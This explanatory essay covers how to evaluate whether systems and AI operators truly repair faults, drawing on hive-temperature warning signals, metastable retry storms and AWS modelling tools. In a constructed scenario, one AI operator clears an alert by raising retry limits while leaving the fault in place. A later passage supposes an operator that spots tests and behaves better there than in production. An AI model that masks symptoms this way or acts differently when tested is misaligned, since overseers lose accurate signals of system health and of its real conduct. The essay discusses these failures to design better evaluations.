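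A study of beehives is closer to the problem of masking, because bees actively hold their hive near 35 °C in summer. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten hives in northern Italy. Five had a heavy mite infestation and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment. The table shows how well each trend separated the two groups, measured by area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

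| Trend in hive temperature | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

In some hives, the temperature stayed steady for weeks while the colony shrank. Ten hives are too few for precise estimates, but a simulation supported the same conclusion. Even with frequent measurements, the signals took about 1,600 days to become statistically significant.

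Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's analysis suggests why a regulated quantity makes a poor indicator. Suppose the measured variable mixes fluctuations from the part of the system that is about to tip with unrelated, steady fluctuations. An alarm goes off when the total variance has risen by 50%. Their formula gives the following warning distances:

| Share of variance from the tipping part at the start | Distance left when the alarm goes off |
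|---|---|
| 100% | 44% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 0.04% |

A well-controlled indicator probably belongs near the bottom of this table, because the controller removes most traces of the disturbance from it. An evaluator would do better to measure how long the compensator's effort or a backlog takes to return to normal.

Most of the negative evidence concerns statistics from records of undisturbed systems, so it is only weak evidence against tests that disturb a system and time its recovery. But a normal recovery time can still mislead. In the server room, this happens when extra heat, rather than fouling, uses up the cooling reserve, so the evaluator has to know which limit the recovery time reflects.

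### Comparing with no action, and watching for longer

A test of an operator needs a comparison run in which nobody intervenes. Without one, the operator gets credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway. Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a server that recovered by itself from a small surge in load, so an agent that restarted it during the surge would appear to have fixed it.

The evaluator gives the runs with and without the agent the same load and the same fault, and repeats them to average out chance. If chance typically changes a run's count of failed requests by 10%, the average of four runs with the agent and the average of four without it will typically differ by about 7%, even if the agent has no effect. With 25 runs of each kind, this falls to about 3%. The evaluator should run these comparisons on a copy of the service, because nobody should leave customers of a live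 service with a fault just to obtain a baseline.

Alvaro and colleagues compared doing nothing with limiting incoming requests in a simulated retry storm. The queue stayed full when they did nothing, but cleared quickly when they cut arrivals from 9.5 to 8 requests a second. Comparing the two runs showed that the lower arrival rate had cleared the queue.

Evaluators also have to keep watching after the service looks healthy, for a period that depends on the slowest process that could undo the recovery. For the leaking payment program, they should watch through at least two of its six-hour cycles to tell whether the leak was repaired or the program only restarted.

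Some systems change state too slowly for any practical test. Alvaro and colleagues modelled two connected servers, based on a real service, and calculated the *mixing time*, roughly how long it takes for the system's starting state to stop affecting its behaviour. It was 10 million seconds, or almost four months. Such a service could run normally throughout a week-long test and still get stuck later.

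### Amazon's tools for finding metastable failures

Testing every combination of load, queue size, timeout and retry limit on a real service would take far too long, because a single load test can take a day or more to set up and run. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, therefore built a series of tools that start with fast approximations and use slow tests only where the approximations predict problems.

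An engineer describes the service in a short program that specifies its queues, worker threads, callers, timeouts and retry rules, with a delay in place of the actual work. The simplest model tracks only the number of requests at the server and the number waiting for a retry. For each combination of these numbers, it calculates the most likely direction of change. Plotting these directions as arrows shows where the service tends to move back towards an empty queue and where it tends to move towards a full one.

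| Tool | What it adds | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Map of arrows | Regions where the service could get stuck | Milliseconds |
| Probability model | Average queue length and recovery time | Seconds |
| Simulator | Individual requests, timeouts and retries | Minutes |
| Emulator | Real cloud machines and networking, but no real work | Hours |
| Stress test of the real service | Everything | Hours or more |

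In the main example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Callers give up after five seconds and retry up to five times. The model predicted that the service would probably not recover from a surge if its queue could hold 150 requests, but would recover if the queue could hold only 35.

The simulator confirmed both predictions. Isaacs and colleagues ran it for five minutes at normal load, ten minutes at 15 requests a second, and then 30 minutes at normal load. Queue length explains the difference in outcomes. A request at the back of a full queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, by which time its caller has given up and retried. With a full queue of 35, the wait is 3.5 seconds and the caller gets an answer in time. A service running at half its capacity can therefore get stuck, and shortening its queue prevents this without adding machines.

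The emulator reproduced the failure with the longer queue, but retries made up a 20% larger fraction of requests than in the simulator. The researchers had not yet explained why. The original probability model predicted queue lengths that differed noticeably from the simulator's in the example with 9.5 requests a second. Alvaro and colleagues corrected the model with data from short simulations, which took about 16 minutes of computing, and its predictions then matched closely.

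These comparisons show that the simpler models can predict what the detailed ones will do. They don't show how often the tools are right about real services, because neither paper reports a rate of correct predictions or false alarms in production. The researchers say that modelling up to three servers was enough to reproduce many problems at a large cloud company, and that finding them took hours instead of weeks. They consider the stress test the most credible result, and think the models have little practical value until a test on the real service confirms them.

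### A constructed evaluation of two AI operators

In a hypothetical evaluation, users send 1,000 requests a second to a service. Each request needs one successful query to a database that can serve 1,500 queries a second. The target is for at least 99.9% of requests to succeed.

Somebody then sets a timeout too short. Callers abandon 28.6% of their queries just before the answer arrives, although the database has already done the work. They retry up to twice, so about 2.3% of requests fail and an alert goes off. Two AI operators each handle this incident in their own copy of the service:

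- Operator A raises the retry limit from two to five. All six attempts now fail for only about 0.05% of requests, and the alert clears. The timeout is still wrong, and retries bring the database's load to 1,400 queries a second.
- Operator B finds the wrong timeout and corrects it. About 2% of attempts still fail for ordinary reasons, and the load is 1,020.

Both operators meet the target, so a benchmark that checked only the alert would pass both. They differ in headroom, the percentage by which load can grow before it reaches the limit. A's headroom is 100/1,400, or 7%, and B's is 480/1,020, or 47%.

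Now suppose traffic growth raises the database's load by 15%. Under A, the database must serve 1,610 queries a second, 110 more than it can handle. The backlog grows, more callers time out, and their retries add load. Under B, the database must serve 1,173 queries a second, which is within its capacity.

A scorecard can record these differences:

| Question | How to check | Operator A | Operator B |
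|---|---|---|---|
| User outcome | Share of requests that succeed | At least 99.9% | At least 99.9% |
| Repair verified at the fault | Inspect the timeout, then switch off retries in a copy | No; about 71% succeed without retries | Yes; about 98% succeed without retries |
| Effort | Retries per 1,000 requests | 400 | 20 |
| Remaining reserve | Ramp test | 7% | 47% |
| Worst-hit component | Load on the busiest part | Database, 93% of capacity | Database, 68% of capacity |
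| Second disturbance | Raise database load by 15% | Fails | Holds |

Measuring recovery time would also distinguish the operators. If the database stops for one second, B's backlog of 1,020 queries clears in about two seconds, at 480 a second. A's backlog of 1,400 clears at 100 a second, which takes at least 14 seconds, and longer if the delay causes more retries.

A looks better in one respect when compared with taking no action. Without any intervention, the database's load would have been 1,368 queries a second, and a 15% increase would have overloaded it anyway. A's workaround added only 32 queries a second and spared users almost all of the failures. Its main harm was clearing the alert, which was the only sign that anything was wrong. If A had reported the workaround and kept the incident open, its first response would have been reasonable.

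The questions need separate answers because a system can do well on one and badly on another. For example, an operator could leave the timeout alone and move the service to a database with a capacity of 2,000. The database would have 43% headroom and the service would survive the second disturbance, but the fault would remain and the company would pay for capacity that retries consume. An operator could also protect the database by sending queries to another team's servers, which might then become the worst-hit component. Adding the answers into one score would create a new aggregate indicator, in which a good user outcome could offset a missing reserve. Setting a minimum for each question avoids this.

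### The limits of testing

A ramp test on operator A's live service could cause the outage it is meant to predict. A small increase in traffic is safer and still informative. If traffic rises by 30 requests a second, the database receives 42 more queries a second under A and about 31 under B. The evaluator can extrapolate from these figures to estimate where each service would reach its limit. That estimate is too optimistic if retries start to multiply before the limit, so the evaluator still has to run the full ramp on a copy of the service.

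However, a copy of a system leaves out some of the conditions the real one faces. Isaacs and colleagues say their models ignore conditions such as competition for processors, thread scheduling and load balancer behaviour. Even their emulator, which ran on the same cloud infrastructure as a real service, did no real work. Evaluators can check a copy by replaying a past incident in it. If the copy recovers in two minutes from an incident that took the live service an hour, its other results deserve little trust.

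An AI operator may also recognise a test from invented company names, a small demonstration shop or a new fault every minute. It might then look for the root cause more carefully than it does in production, or choose whatever it expects the grader to reward. Replaying real incidents with realistic data makes a test harder to recognise. Evaluators can also compare the operator's behaviour in tests and in production. If it repairs the cause of most leaks in tests but mostly restarts leaking programs in production, its test score is a poor guide to how it handles real leaks.

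Finally, a passed test covers only the disturbances that the evaluator tried. Operator B's service survives a 15% rise in load, but losing a third of the database's machines would cut the database's capacity to 1,000 queries a second, below the 1,020 that the service needs. Even mathematical proofs have this limit. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a system will recover from every shock that a specified adversary can cause, but they expect new adversaries to expose new weaknesses.
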